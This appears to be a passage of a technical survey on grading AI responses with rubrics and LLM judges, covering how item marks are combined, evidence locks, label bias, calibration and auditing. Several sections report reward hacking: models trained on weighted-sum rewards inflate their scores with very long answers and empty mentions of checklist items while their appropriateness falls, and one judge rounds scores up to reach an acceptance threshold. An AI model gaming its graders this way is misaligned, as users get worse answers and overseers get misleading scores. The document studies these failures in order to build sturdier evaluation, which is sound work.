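The 31% gain is often the headline figure, but it compares having a rubric with having none. It says nothing about whether code or the judge should combine the items. In a separate experiment that trained on HealthBench questions, all the rewards were judge-given ratings:

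| What the judge saw besides the question and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from the reference answer | 35.9% |

So a reference answer alone provided about two-thirds of the improvement that came from a rubric based on it.

The comparison between implicit and explicit aggregation also changes how the judge assesses the response. The explicit judge assessed each item independently, while the implicit judge assessed the response once, so the difference could come from the marks as well as from how the program combined them.

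The implicit judge may not have used the importance labels. When Gunjal and colleagues removed labels such as "Essential" and "Optional", the trained model scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% when the judge had them. Either the labels had little effect on the ratings or their effect didn't help training. The judge outputs only a single number, so an auditor couldn't tell which from its output.

The developers of KMed-31B published a newer comparison in November 2026, and it came out differently. They trained a medical model for 200 steps with each kind of reward:

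| Benchmark | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 56.19 | 50.50 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.82 | 31.94 |
| HealthBench Professional | 68.30 | 64.07 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.57 | 53.45 |

Explicit aggregation led on both benchmarks until the developers adjusted for length. HealthBench itself adds up marks in code, so the unadjusted score rewards much the same behaviour as the explicit training reward. The adjusted score is

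$$s_{\text{len}} = s - c(\ell - 2000)$$

where $s$ is the original score on a scale from 0 to 1, $\ell$ is the number of characters in the answer, and $c$ is 0.0000784 for HealthBench Hard and 0.0000294 for HealthBench Professional. Working backwards from the scores, the explicit model's answers on HealthBench Hard averaged about 8,700 characters and the implicit model's about 4,400.

The size of the penalty is a convention, but the reversal doesn't depend on its exact value. The two models would have tied on HealthBench Hard with a penalty about a sixth as large, and on HealthBench Professional with one about a third as large.

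During training, the explicit model's responses came to meet 89.6% of the positive items, compared with 72.9% for the implicit model's. The developers suggest that a judge stops raising its overall rating once meeting more items no longer changes its assessment, whereas a program adds points for every item met. Training on the program's score therefore encourages longer responses.

### How easy items make up for a missed one

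The longer answers might still be better, since they meet more items. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this with a second set of items that the model never trained on. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the usual HealthBench score, based on items specific to each conversation. Appropriateness is based on the second set, which contains items that physicians agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear and not buried in other text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both.

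| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same items, in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same items, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage and cut appropriateness by more than half. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' items.

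The problem with a weighted sum is that points for easy items can make up for missing a hard one. If $p_i$ is the probability that the chatbot meets item $i$, its expected score (ignoring clipping) is the sum of $w_i p_i$ divided by the available points. Raising the probability of giving a next step by 10 percentage points adds 0.1 × 2/12, or about 0.017, to the expected score, whether or not the chatbot gets the cause right. A chatbot that can't diagnose dishwashers can therefore still raise its score by learning to cite manuals, suggest next steps and keep its replies short.

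With the grouping above, the value of a next step depends on the other items in its group. Suppose the chatbot avoids false statements 90% of the time and succeeds on each item independently of the others. If it names the right cause 20% of the time, the same improvement is worth 0.1 × 11/16 × 0.2 × 0.9, or about 0.012. If it names the right cause 90% of the time, the improvement is worth about 0.056.

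The researchers also measured these incentives by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points but lowered the grouped score by 0.3. Deleting the most important advice lowered the weighted sum by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it, and lowered the grouped score by 0.8. Grouping therefore removed the gain from empty mentions but didn't increase the penalty for leaving out essential advice.

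Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and a single overall score recovered nearly 40%. Every reward in the table still left the model well below its starting level, so the weighted sum can't be the only cause. The researchers found that responses also kept getting longer under grouped rewards, because the program still adds up the groups.

They present this as a change in aggregation alone, since the wording of the items stayed the same. But the judge's task also changed, because in the grouped version it gave one verdict for each group, and no program multiplied separate marks together. The results show that larger units of judgment helped, but not that a program applying the grouping formula to item marks would have done equally well. The larger units also leave less to audit, because a failed group doesn't reveal which item the response missed.

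Training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, neither grouping the original items nor asking for one overall score recovered more than 3.2 points.

### When the way of combining marks hardly matters

These results come from training, where a model has thousands of chances to find out which items are cheapest. The choice may matter less when a developer only wants to compare existing responses. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, kept the items and marks fixed and changed only how a program combined them. They then counted how often the better response in a pair got the higher score:

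| How the program combined the marks | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| One weighted list | 73.20% | 73.00% |
| Weighted tree, with items under broader headings | 72.60% | 71.33% |
| List with an alternative weighting | 72.20% | 73.27% |
| Tree with the alternative weighting | 72.53% | 71.33% |

The best alternative beat the simple list by 0.27 percentage points with one judge, and no alternative beat it with the other. If the test used all 1,500 examples in Qian and colleagues' analysis set, that gain amounts to four pairs. They conclude that developers should focus on the items. Their experiment supports this for different kinds of weighted sum, but it didn't include a mandatory item or a score set by the judge.

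*Rubrics Carry the Standard*, published in October 2026, compares scoring by a program with scoring by a judge. It introduces 12 fictional cloud computing systems with known security problems and 72 reports on them, 24 correct and 48 with one planted flaw each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the reports against two sets of checks, one written by hand and one generated by Claude Opus 5.5. It applied each set in three ways: as a yes-or-no checklist, where a report had to pass every check; as a paragraph, which it read as a whole before giving a verdict; and as 1-to-5 scales, where a report had to score at least 4 on every scale.

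| Format | Correct reports passed, hand-written checks | Correct reports passed, generated checks |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| Paragraph | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| Scales | 95.8% | 8.3% |

All six combinations caught every flawed report. The format changed the pass rate by a few points at most, while the content of the checks changed it by about 90 points. Correct reports failed the generated checks mainly because those checks required things the task hadn't asked for, such as advice on fixing the problem. A judge will apply such a requirement in much the same way whether it reads it in a paragraph or a checklist.

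The exception came from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked whether model-written answers and summaries were faithful to their sources. Only 41.2% of the faithful responses passed when ten generic checks were presented as a checklist, compared with 75.0% when the checks were written as a paragraph. Some checks forbade any conclusion the source didn't directly state, but answering a question from several passages often requires a small inference. One such inference was enough to fail a response on the checklist, but a judge reading the paragraph could still pass it.

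A program can also score leniently if its rule is less strict. On a larger set of security reports, the generated checks passed 5.6% of correct reports when every answer had to be "yes", and 69.4% when the rule allowed one "no". The judge's answers were the same in both cases. However, the looser rule also passes any flawed report that only one check caught.

Whether code or the judge sets the score therefore matters most when a single borderline mark can decide the result. A strict gate needs very accurate marks on its mandatory items, and a sum needs protection against a model that raises its score by meeting easy items.

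### Why the written weights can mislead

Published weights don't fully describe how much each item affects the results, even when a program applies them exactly. For two responses $i$ and $j$ to the same question, and ignoring clipping, the difference in score is

$$R_i - R_j = \frac{\sum_k w_k (m_{ik} - m_{jk})}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

where $m_{ik}$ is the mark of response $i$ on item $k$. If every response meets an item, the two marks are always equal and the item drops out. When every reply is under 200 words, item D adds 2/12 to all of them and can't affect their ranking.

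An item that nearly every response meets does little to separate the scores. The spread that an item adds to the scores, measured as a standard deviation in points, is $w\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $w$ is the item's weight and $p$ is the share of responses that meet it. If 98% of replies name the correct cause (item A, weight 5) and half give a next step (item C, weight 2), item A adds a spread of 0.7 points and item C adds 1.0. Item C therefore separates the replies more, despite its lower weight. Item A is still worth keeping because it will show if a later version of the chatbot starts to get the cause wrong.

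Partial credit can have the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives the example of a score for similarity to a reference text, which can be above 0.9 whether a response has one mistake or ten. It proposes spreading out the scores within each group of responses before adding them.

The judge's mistakes also change an item's influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* defines an item's reward gain as the difference between its average score on responses that truly meet it and on those that don't. The item's effective weight is its written weight times this gain. For yes-or-no marks, the gain follows from the two error rates:

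$$\Delta = (1 - r) - a$$

where $r$ is the rate of false rejects and $a$ the rate of false accepts. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 40% of replies that give the wrong cause and wrongly rejects 20% that give the right one. The gain for item A is 0.4, so its effective weight is 5 × 0.4 = 2. If a program counts the words without error, item D has a gain of 1 and an effective weight of 2. On average, a correct diagnosis then raises the score no more than staying under the word limit.

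With Mistral-7B as the judge, yes-or-no marks had an average gain of 0.71 and a standard deviation of about 0.37 across items. Stronger judges make fewer mistakes, so their effective weights should be closer to the written ones.

Rescaling each item's marks to make all the gains equal usually made the results worse, even though the researchers used the true labels, which a developer normally wouldn't have. With raw confidence scores, the share of response groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Rescaling also magnifies the judge's errors. To raise item A's gain from 0.4 to 1, the program has to multiply its marks by 2.5, which also multiplies the effect of every wrong mark on the score by 2.5.

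The same paper reports that using a benchmark's official weights instead of equal weights lowered this ranking accuracy in four of ten settings. However, it defines the correct ranking by how many items each response meets, regardless of their importance. Ranking by the official weights would often give a different order even if the judge made no mistakes, so this test can't show that the weights are bad.

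Two October 2026 papers suggest different reasons for unequal weights. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) argues that weights should reflect each item's importance. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) objects that equal weights give an uncertain mark on tone as much influence as a confident mark on format. These aims can conflict. In the dishwasher rubric, the cause is both the most important item and one of the hardest to check, so lowering the weight of uncertain items would make the cause matter less and the word limit matter more.

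### Finding the items that decide a verdict

A weighted sum shows what each item contributed to a score, because the record lists each item's points. An all-must-pass rule is harder to interpret, since a reply that fails three items would have failed on any one of them alone.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* divides responsibility for a fail verdict among the rubric items using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a result among the players who produced it. If we add the items to an empty rubric in random order, the verdict changes from pass to fail at the first failed item. Each failed item is equally likely to be first, so when a response fails $n$ items, each of those items gets a share of $1/n$ and the others get nothing.

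An auditor who knows whether each response should have passed can add up these shares. An item earns credit for failing bad responses and blame for failing good ones. This table adapts an example from the paper to the first four dishwasher items:

| Reply | Should it pass? | Failed items | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A | A: 1 credit |
| 2 | No | A, B | A and B: 1/2 credit each |
| 3 | No | B, C, D | B, C and D: 1/3 credit each |
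| 4 | Yes | D | D: 1 blame |

Item A has 1.5 credits and is the only item that reply 1 failed, so deleting it would let a bad reply pass. Item D has a third of a credit and one point of blame. Deleting it would let the good reply 4 pass, and reply 3 would still fail because of B and C. A count of failures would not show this difference, because A, B and D each have two failures.

The calculation needs only the stored marks and one pass-or-fail label for each response, so the auditor doesn't have to run the judge again. The auditor must know the rule that turns marks into a verdict. If the judge sets the verdict itself, the auditor would have to remove an item from the prompt and have the judge grade every response again.

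The researchers used this method to examine what happened when Claude models revised the security rubrics without labels. The models deleted 186 checks over several rounds. Of these, 78 had caught a flawed report that no other check caught, and only 2 had helped to fail a correct one. The models had described some of the most useful checks as vague.

The credits depend on which other items are in the rubric. An auditor could safely delete either B or C in the example, but after deleting both, only D would catch reply 3, so the auditor needs to recalculate the credits after each deletion. An item with no credit may still be useful. If none of the labelled replies contains a dangerous instruction, a safety item will get no credit, however much it would matter when such a reply appeared.

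## Requiring quoted evidence before the marks

An evidence lock makes the judge write down its evidence before it marks anything. A program saves that evidence, and the later marks and score must be based only on it. This should make it harder for a judge to choose a score first and find reasons afterwards, and it gives an auditor passages to look up.

Without a lock, the judge can ignore what it found. The Rigor Auditor in *The Last Human-Written Paper* gave middling scores to papers whose critical defects it had just listed. It also rounded up its overall mean for 17 of 23 papers, just far enough to reach the acceptance threshold.

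### The steps on items A and B

Take the dishwasher reply "The filter is probably clogged, so the water can't reach the pump. Lift the filter out and rinse it." A strict lock would work like this:

1. The judge reads the reply and copies out evidence for each item, without giving any marks. For item A, the correct cause, it copies "The filter is probably clogged". For item B, a source, it finds nothing to copy and writes "no source found".
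2. A program checks that the quotation appears word for word in the reply, then saves the record.
3. In a new call, the judge receives the rubric and the saved record, but not the reply. It marks A as met and B as not met.
4. After the judge has marked the other items in the same way, the program adds up the points and returns 9/12.

Suppose the reply also said "as the manual recommends" and the judge missed those words in step 1. The judge would still mark B as not met in step 3, and the reply would get 9/12 instead of 12/12. The judge couldn't correct the mistake because it would no longer have access to the reply, but an auditor could find it by searching the reply for a source.

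The program's check in step 2 is also limited, because matching the text shows only that the passage exists. *SoK* separates that question from two others: whether the passage means in context what the judge takes it to mean, and whether it earns the points. If a reply said "This doesn't sound like a clogged filter", the judge could quote "a clogged filter" as evidence for item A, and the quotation would pass.

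An omission has no passage to quote, so *SoK* asks for a written reason instead. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which concerns AI-written clinical notes, a model first lists the important facts from the transcript of a consultation, and a later call checks the note for each one. In one version, another call looks again for the facts judged absent. For item B, a developer could list what counts as a source, such as a link, a manual or a named expert, and have the judge report on each. A second search would be useful here, because a careless one may miss a source and lead the judge to report "no source found".

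Developers treat failed quotations in different ways. *Reveree* (2026), which evaluates AI agents on reverse engineering, gives no credit for a stage unless the judge cites a step and a short verbatim quote. *SoK* argues that an invalid quote is the grading system's error, so it should lead to another run, an abstention or a human decision, never a deduction. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) uses the share of quotations that match the source as one signal of whether to trust the verdict. Under the *Reveree* rule, a correct reply would lose 5 points if the judge misquoted it on item A. On item E, the same rule would help the reply, because the judge couldn't deduct points for a false statement it misquoted.

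### Source labels, padding and confident tone

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether a lock protects judges from irrelevant cues. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of the tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they differed little in quality. Two people checked 100 of the pairs; one called 94 of them ties and the other 92.

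The researchers labelled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of a traditional program. They then swapped the labels, replaced them with meaningless badges, or removed them. In a further test, the judge saw the swapped labels, gave a verdict, and then saw the "true" ones. (For paraphrases by one model, neither arrangement was really true, but a label still told the judge nothing about quality.)

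They compared three protocols. In the baseline, the judge gives a verdict and a short explanation. In the second, the judge is told to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge writes notes on each of these criteria with quoted passages. The notes are then locked, and the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only the notes.

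This table gives the share of verdicts that changed after the researchers revealed the true labels:

| Judge | Baseline | Criteria without a lock | Locked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 80% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 76% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83% | 82% | 18% |
| Zephyr 7B | 82% | 80% | 15% |

The judges may have been reacting to the correction itself rather than to the new labels. Under the baseline prompt, Mistral chose the first summary in all 1,000 pairs, both with swapped labels and with true labels from the start. If the reveal test used the same pairs, a judge responding only to the labels should have kept its verdicts, but Mistral changed 76% of them. A control that asked the judge to reconsider without new labels would help show whether the correction alone caused these changes.

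Ties account for much of the lock's advantage. With no labels, the judges called 82% to 94% of pairs a tie under the lock and 71% to 84% with criteria alone. They never called a tie under the baseline prompt, although it allowed ties. A tie was usually the right answer for these pairs, and a judge that gives one both before and after the reveal hasn't changed its verdict. But the test doesn't show whether a judge under the lock can still tell a good summary from a bad one.

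The lock didn't keep every judge neutral, either. Gemma chose a winner in only 77 of 1,000 pairs when it saw swapped labels, but it revised 22% of its verdicts after the reveal. If both figures come from the same pairs, at least 14% of all pairs went from a tie to a winner.

The researchers also padded one summary with redundant text or rewrote it in a more assertive tone. The table shows how many percentage points that summary gained in its share of the verdicts:

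| Protocol | Padding | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 to 11 | 4 to 11 |
| Criteria without a lock | 9 to 14 | 8 to 14 |
| Locked evidence | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |

Considering the criteria without a lock made the judges easier to sway. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that an assertive tone earns too much credit under criteria such as fluency. Ties may also have contributed, because a judge that starts with a tie is easier to sway than a baseline judge, which has already picked a winner and must reverse its choice.

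Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals or repeated runs with different random seeds, and they tested only summaries. Their lock is also weaker than the one in the dishwasher example, because the prompt they print for it still includes the document, both summaries and the labels, and only an instruction keeps the judge from using them.

Labels still affect newer judges, though usually less. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three current models score the writing quality of four documents under six filenames, such as "Document_from_Claude". Average effects were around 0.1 to 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but Claude Sonnet 5.5's average score for one document varied by up to 0.85 points depending on the filename. Labels naming an AI model lowered the average scores given by GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon and raised those given by Sonnet.

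These judges had no rubric. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rate sets of story ideas using a rubric with four criteria. Scores were 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt called a set "your own selection" than when it attributed the same set to another model. Neither experiment included a lock, so the protection that Tapwal and colleagues found remains untested on such models.

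### When the judge can no longer see the answers

Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, tested a strict lock on stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and it made them worse. The test used 1,500 pairs of answers from three datasets with human preferences. Each judge saw every pair in both orders under four protocols, for a total of 24,000 judgments:

- **Standard:** the judge reads both answers, explains its reasoning and picks A, B or a tie.
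- **Structured:** in the same single call, it must also list criteria and exact evidence from both answers.
- **Evidence lock:** one call extracts evidence without saying which answer is better. A second call sees only that record and decides.
- **Pointwise lock:** one call assesses each answer on its own, and a third call compares the two saved assessments.

The table shows how often the judges agreed with the human preference and how often their verdict changed with the order of the answers. Figures marked "about" come from adding Singh's reported differences to the standard rate.

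| Protocol | Agreement, Sonnet 4.5 | Agreement, GPT-5 | Changed with order, Sonnet 4.5 | Changed with order, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.3% | 75.8% | 10.9% | 8.3% |
| Structured | 76.0% | 75.6% | about 9.4% | about 7.8% |
| Evidence lock | 71.7% | 70.0% | 18.9% | 15.9% |
| Pointwise lock | 67.3% | 69.2% | about 18.6% | about 12.7% |

Compared with structured judging, the evidence lock lowered agreement by 4.3 percentage points for Sonnet (95% interval 2.8 to 5.7) and 5.6 for GPT-5 (4.2 to 7.0). Order inconsistency rose by 9.5 and 8.0 points, respectively. Under the lock, agreement was also lower than under standard judging for both judges on all three datasets. Structured judging stayed close to standard judging, so asking for evidence did no measurable harm.

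Singh favors the explanation that the record leaves out information needed for the decision. A separate analysis of Sonnet's explanations supports this. Under structured judging, 72.1% of them included the criterion that had decided the matter for the human annotators, compared with 65.2% under the lock. A model assigned these labels, so Singh treats them as secondary evidence.

Even a careful judge can't recover information that is missing from the record. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes a fluent, cautious answer that declined to guess because information seemed to be missing. A judge flagged it only after seeing the three passages the answer was supposed to use.

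The experiment can't isolate the cause, because the lock also adds a call, separates extraction from the decision and freezes the record. A useful control would keep the two calls but show the second call both the record and the answers. Some of the added order inconsistency may also be random, since the judge writes a new record for each order. Running the same order twice would show how much of it is random.

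### Why the two experiments disagree

Tapwal and colleagues measured whether irrelevant cues changed a verdict, while Singh measured agreement with human choices. A tie was usually correct on the paraphrased summaries, but it always counted as wrong in Singh's test, which used only pairs with a human winner.

A few extra ties could explain Singh's result for Sonnet. Suppose the lock turned a random 6% of Sonnet's structured verdicts into ties, independently in each order. Agreement would fall by 0.06 × 76%, or 4.6 points. The share of verdicts that changed with the order would rise from 9.4% to about 19.6%, because a tie in one order would rarely coincide with a tie in the other. Both changes are close to what Singh found, but this is only a possibility, because Singh doesn't report how often each protocol produced ties. Missing information could also have caused the ties.

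The models differ too. Under the baseline prompt, the small judges always picked a winner between near-identical summaries, so anything that made them pick one less readily could improve their verdicts a lot. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 already gave the same verdict in both orders about 90% of the time.

The most important difference for a rubric judge is whether the scorer still has the response. In Singh's lock, the deciding call receives neither the answers nor the user's question. A record might note that one dishwasher reply names a clogged filter and the other cites a manual, but without the question, the judge can't tell which matters more. A fixed rubric would reduce this problem because it specifies what the first call should look for and weights the cause above the source. Singh's judges had to choose their own criteria, so the loss could be smaller with a rubric.

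In some cases, a written record is easier to judge than the original material. *EVIDENT* (2026) evaluates AI agents that use graphical interfaces. One model describes each screenshot in text, and the judge checks the agent's final answer against those descriptions. The judge's verdicts matched human judgments 89% to 97% of the time, more often than when it used the raw screenshots. The descriptions replace only a long series of images, and the judge still reads the answer itself. A judge can likewise read a two-sentence reply about a dishwasher directly, without a written record of it.

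Singh recommends keeping the source answers available when the judge decides. The structured protocol does this and produces quoted evidence without a measurable loss of agreement. For Sonnet, it used 46% more tokens than standard judging, while the evidence lock used more than three times as many. But a judge that can see the reply can still mark from an overall impression and ignore the evidence it quoted. A strict lock prevents this, but the judge then can't use anything the first call missed.

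### RULERS: a fixed checklist and checked quotations

In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) present RULERS, a system that keeps the checklist fixed instead of the evidence. The judge reads the whole text when it marks.

First, a language model turns a written rubric into a checklist with descriptions of score levels and rules for evidence. A program saves this checklist and reuses it unchanged for every text. The judge then marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and supplies quotations from numbered sentences, and a program checks the quotations. Finally, a statistical model fitted to 200 human-graded texts converts the results into a grade.

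Saving the checklist makes grading more uniform, but chance still affects which checklist the program saves. The researchers converted a rubric for summaries three times. Each checklist had 20 items, but the number of items requiring a sentence-level quotation had a standard deviation of about 7.

RULERS also has the judge give its checklist marks before the quotations. The judge may therefore choose a quotation to suit a mark it has already given, just as it may write reasons to suit an earlier mark.

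Hong and colleagues compared RULERS with four other methods, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3.1 models on four datasets. They measured agreement with human grades by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and penalizes large errors more than small ones. RULERS did best in 14 of the 16 model-dataset combinations, although some of its leads were very small.

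*AutoSCORE* also extracts evidence before scoring. One agent lists the parts of a student's answer that matter to the rubric, and a second scores the answer using both the list and the original text. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) report consistent gains over direct scoring. In the comparison by Hong and colleagues, which used different datasets, the method beat direct scoring in only 4 of 16 combinations.

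The table shows agreement for GPT-4o-mini. "Calibrated" means the researchers applied the same kind of statistical adjustment to the other method's scores. CheckEval is another checklist method.

| Texts | Direct score | Direct score, calibrated | CheckEval, calibrated | RULERS | RULERS without quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
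| English learners' essays | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Descriptions of structured data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

Calibration alone closed about a third of the gap between direct scoring and RULERS on the two essay datasets, and over half on the other two. RULERS clearly outperformed calibrated CheckEval only on the essays.

The quotations seem to have contributed little to agreement. Removing them lowered it by 0.02 to 0.05 on all four datasets, but the standard errors are too large for any one of these drops to be convincing on its own. Quotations may still be worth requiring, because a reader can check them.

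### Does calibration make the score harder to trace?

In the dishwasher rubric, a reader can see that item C contributed 2 of the 12 points. RULERS gives no such breakdown. It first combines the checklist marks into a rounded score for each trait, such as organization or use of evidence. In a worked example, a student essay got 4, 4, 3 and 3 on four traits, a mean of 3.5, but its final grade was 4, the same as the human grader's.

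To get from the trait scores to the grade, a regression also uses the length of the essay, the judge's confidence, its uncertainty and an indicator for ties. With their squares and products, these eight numbers become 44 terms. A second step converts the regression's prediction, $z$, into a grade (apart from clipping):

$$\hat{y} = \operatorname{round}\left[F_Y^{-1}\big(F_Z(z)\big)\right]$$

$F_Z(z)$ is the share of the human-graded calibration texts with a prediction no higher than $z$, and $F_Y^{-1}$ gives the human grade at the same rank. If an essay's prediction is higher than 70% of the calibration predictions, the essay gets the grade 70% of the way up the sorted list of human grades. Its score therefore depends on how people graded other essays as well as on its own marks.

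Two texts with identical marks can get different grades because one is longer or the judge was more confident about it. For example, two dishwasher replies of 90 and 180 words could both meet the word limit and earn 9/12, but then receive different calibrated scores.

The products also mean that a better mark could lower the score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the regression predicts $1 + 0.8a + 0.5b - 0.2ab$ from two trait scores, $a$ and $b$. Raising $a$ by one point changes the prediction by $0.8 - 0.2b$, which adds 0.2 when $b$ is 3 but subtracts 0.2 when $b$ is 5. Nothing in the method as described prevents this. An auditor who has the fitted model can check for it by changing each mark and recalculating the grade, without calling the judge again.

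A calibrated score can still be faithful to the marks under the definition used here, if the record states the full rule and includes every other input. But explaining to a student why an essay got a 4 would mean explaining 44 fitted terms.

*SoK* also objects that fitting weights to human scores, as RULERS does, changes the grading standard, so an examiner should review and adopt the result. If the human graders tended to favour long essays, the regression can reward length even if the rubric never mentions it.

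Some correction may still be necessary, since a judge can be consistently stricter or more lenient than people. A developer could add or subtract the judge's average error, which would leave each item's contribution visible. Hong and colleagues don't test how much this would reduce agreement. They keep the regression even when they remove the step that matches ranks, so their results don't show how well a plain sum of the checklist marks would have done.

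## What an auditor can establish from the record

Suppose a judge grades the dishwasher reply without a rubric and writes, "Clear and practical, though some references would have helped. 7.5 out of 10." If the reply does cite a manual, an auditor can tell that the judge missed it, but not how many points the judge deducted for it. The auditor also can't tell whether the judge looked for false statements. With the rubric, the same grade comes with five marks that the auditor can check one by one. The auditor would find the mistake in item B, and correcting it would raise the score from 9/12 to 12/12.

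*SoK* calls grading auditable when someone can check the standard, how the grader applied it to each answer, and the final decision. By that definition, a rubric with recorded marks and a computed total is more auditable than a free-form justification.

Item marks don't show why the judge gave them, and they leave out any fault that no item covers. *SoK* describes a Polish study in which an LLM judge had an exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The judge gave three model-written court judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

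A rubric can also miss merits. In *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI* (2026), the yes-or-no questions for grading engineering work followed the solution taught in lectures, and the AI grader could not recognize correct reasoning that used a different approach. A judge writing freely might notice such merits. As a compromise, *SoK* suggests reserving up to a tenth of the points for merits the rubric doesn't cover and awarding those points only with a written reason.

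### What to keep

| Keep | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The response and the judge's full prompt | To repeat the grading with the same input |
| The rubric version and its weights | To know which standard applied to which response |
| Every raw mark, including abstentions and repeated runs | To see disagreements that a majority vote hides |
| Reasons and quoted passages | To find the part of the response behind a mark |
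| The exact judge version and settings | To notice when a different model gave the marks |
| The scoring code | To recompute the total, including special cases |
| Human changes, beside the original marks | To separate the judge's errors from the reviewer's |

The code matters because it determines how an abstention affects the score. When a judge can't assess an item, Rao and Callison-Burch let the developer skip it or count it as zero, among other options. If the dishwasher judge abstains on item B, skipping it gives 9/9, or 1.00, and counting it as zero gives 9/12, or 0.75.

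The record should also describe how the judge graded. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes chat-based exams in which the judge graded each turn and based its final grade on the accumulated results. A different model later graded 40 finished transcripts from scratch, using the same rubric and rules, and gave the same grade only 35% of the time. The original judge had awarded the top grade 20 times, and the new one did so twice. Because both the model and the method had changed, we can't tell from this comparison which caused the difference.

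Even with a complete record, an auditor may be unable to run the same judge again. During the essay study in *LLM Judges as Raters*, a provider withdrew access to one of the model versions. Upgrades within a model family also shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale, or about 1.6 points on a 12-point rubric. *LLM Judges as Raters* recommends regularly regrading a fixed set of texts to detect such shifts, and 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five.

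### Human graders leave gaps too

Human grades don't always follow from recorded marks either. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, two of the researchers regraded ten of the exams without seeing the machine's grades. They disagreed, partly over whether to average the parts of an exam or follow the stated policy of grading by the weakest part. If two graders both gave the parts 5, 5 and 2, one who averaged would grade the exam 4, and one who followed the stated policy would grade it 2.

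According to *SoK*, German law allows this kind of gap, since an examiner may depart from a point scheme and candidates have no right to a reason for every point. Such schemes still help graders agree. In one German mock exam, grades for the same work had a spread of 5.25 points among graders without a scheme and 2.94 points among those with one.

### The audit in order

The checks that take the least work come first, because a failure there can make the more laborious ones pointless. The auditor should set each limit before seeing the results.

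| Step | What the auditor does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rebuilds the judge's input for several records | Nothing is missing, and all the scores under comparison share a rubric and judge version |
| 2 | Recomputes every total | Every total matches, allowing for stated rounding |
| 3 | Searches the responses for every quotation | Every quotation appears, if necessary after a rerun |
| 4 | Has the judge grade responses with known outcomes | Every score falls in its expected range |
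| 5 | Has the judge grade a sample again | The share of decisions that change is below the limit |
| 6 | Compares sampled marks with independent human labels | For each item, both error rates are below their limits |
| 7 | Compares reasons with marks in the same sample | Someone has re-marked every item with a contradiction, and the rate of contradictions is below the limit |
| 8 | Edits marks, if the judge writes the score itself | The score follows edited marks as often as unedited ones |
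| 9 | Has an expert assess some responses without the rubric | The expert finds no serious problem that the items can't register |

A failed step should have consequences. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) presents an evaluation tool that tries three judges for each rubric and compares them with human labels. If none passes, the tool withholds the automated total and flags the rubric for human review. The paper describes this as a local quality check, not proof that a judge is right in general.

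Agreement between judges can't replace human labels in step 6. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), researchers rewrote the rubric clauses that judges disagreed on, without using human labels. The judges then agreed more with each other, but no more with people than before.

If an audit reveals a flaw in the rubric, *SoK* recommends issuing a new version and regrading every answer on the changed criteria. Correcting only the audited answers would leave the rest graded on the old criteria.

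### Responses with known outcomes

For step 4, *SoK* proposes tests with answers whose correct scores are clear in advance. An empty answer, an off-topic one and a copy of the question should score near zero, and a reference solution should score high. The auditor then makes controlled changes to a real answer:

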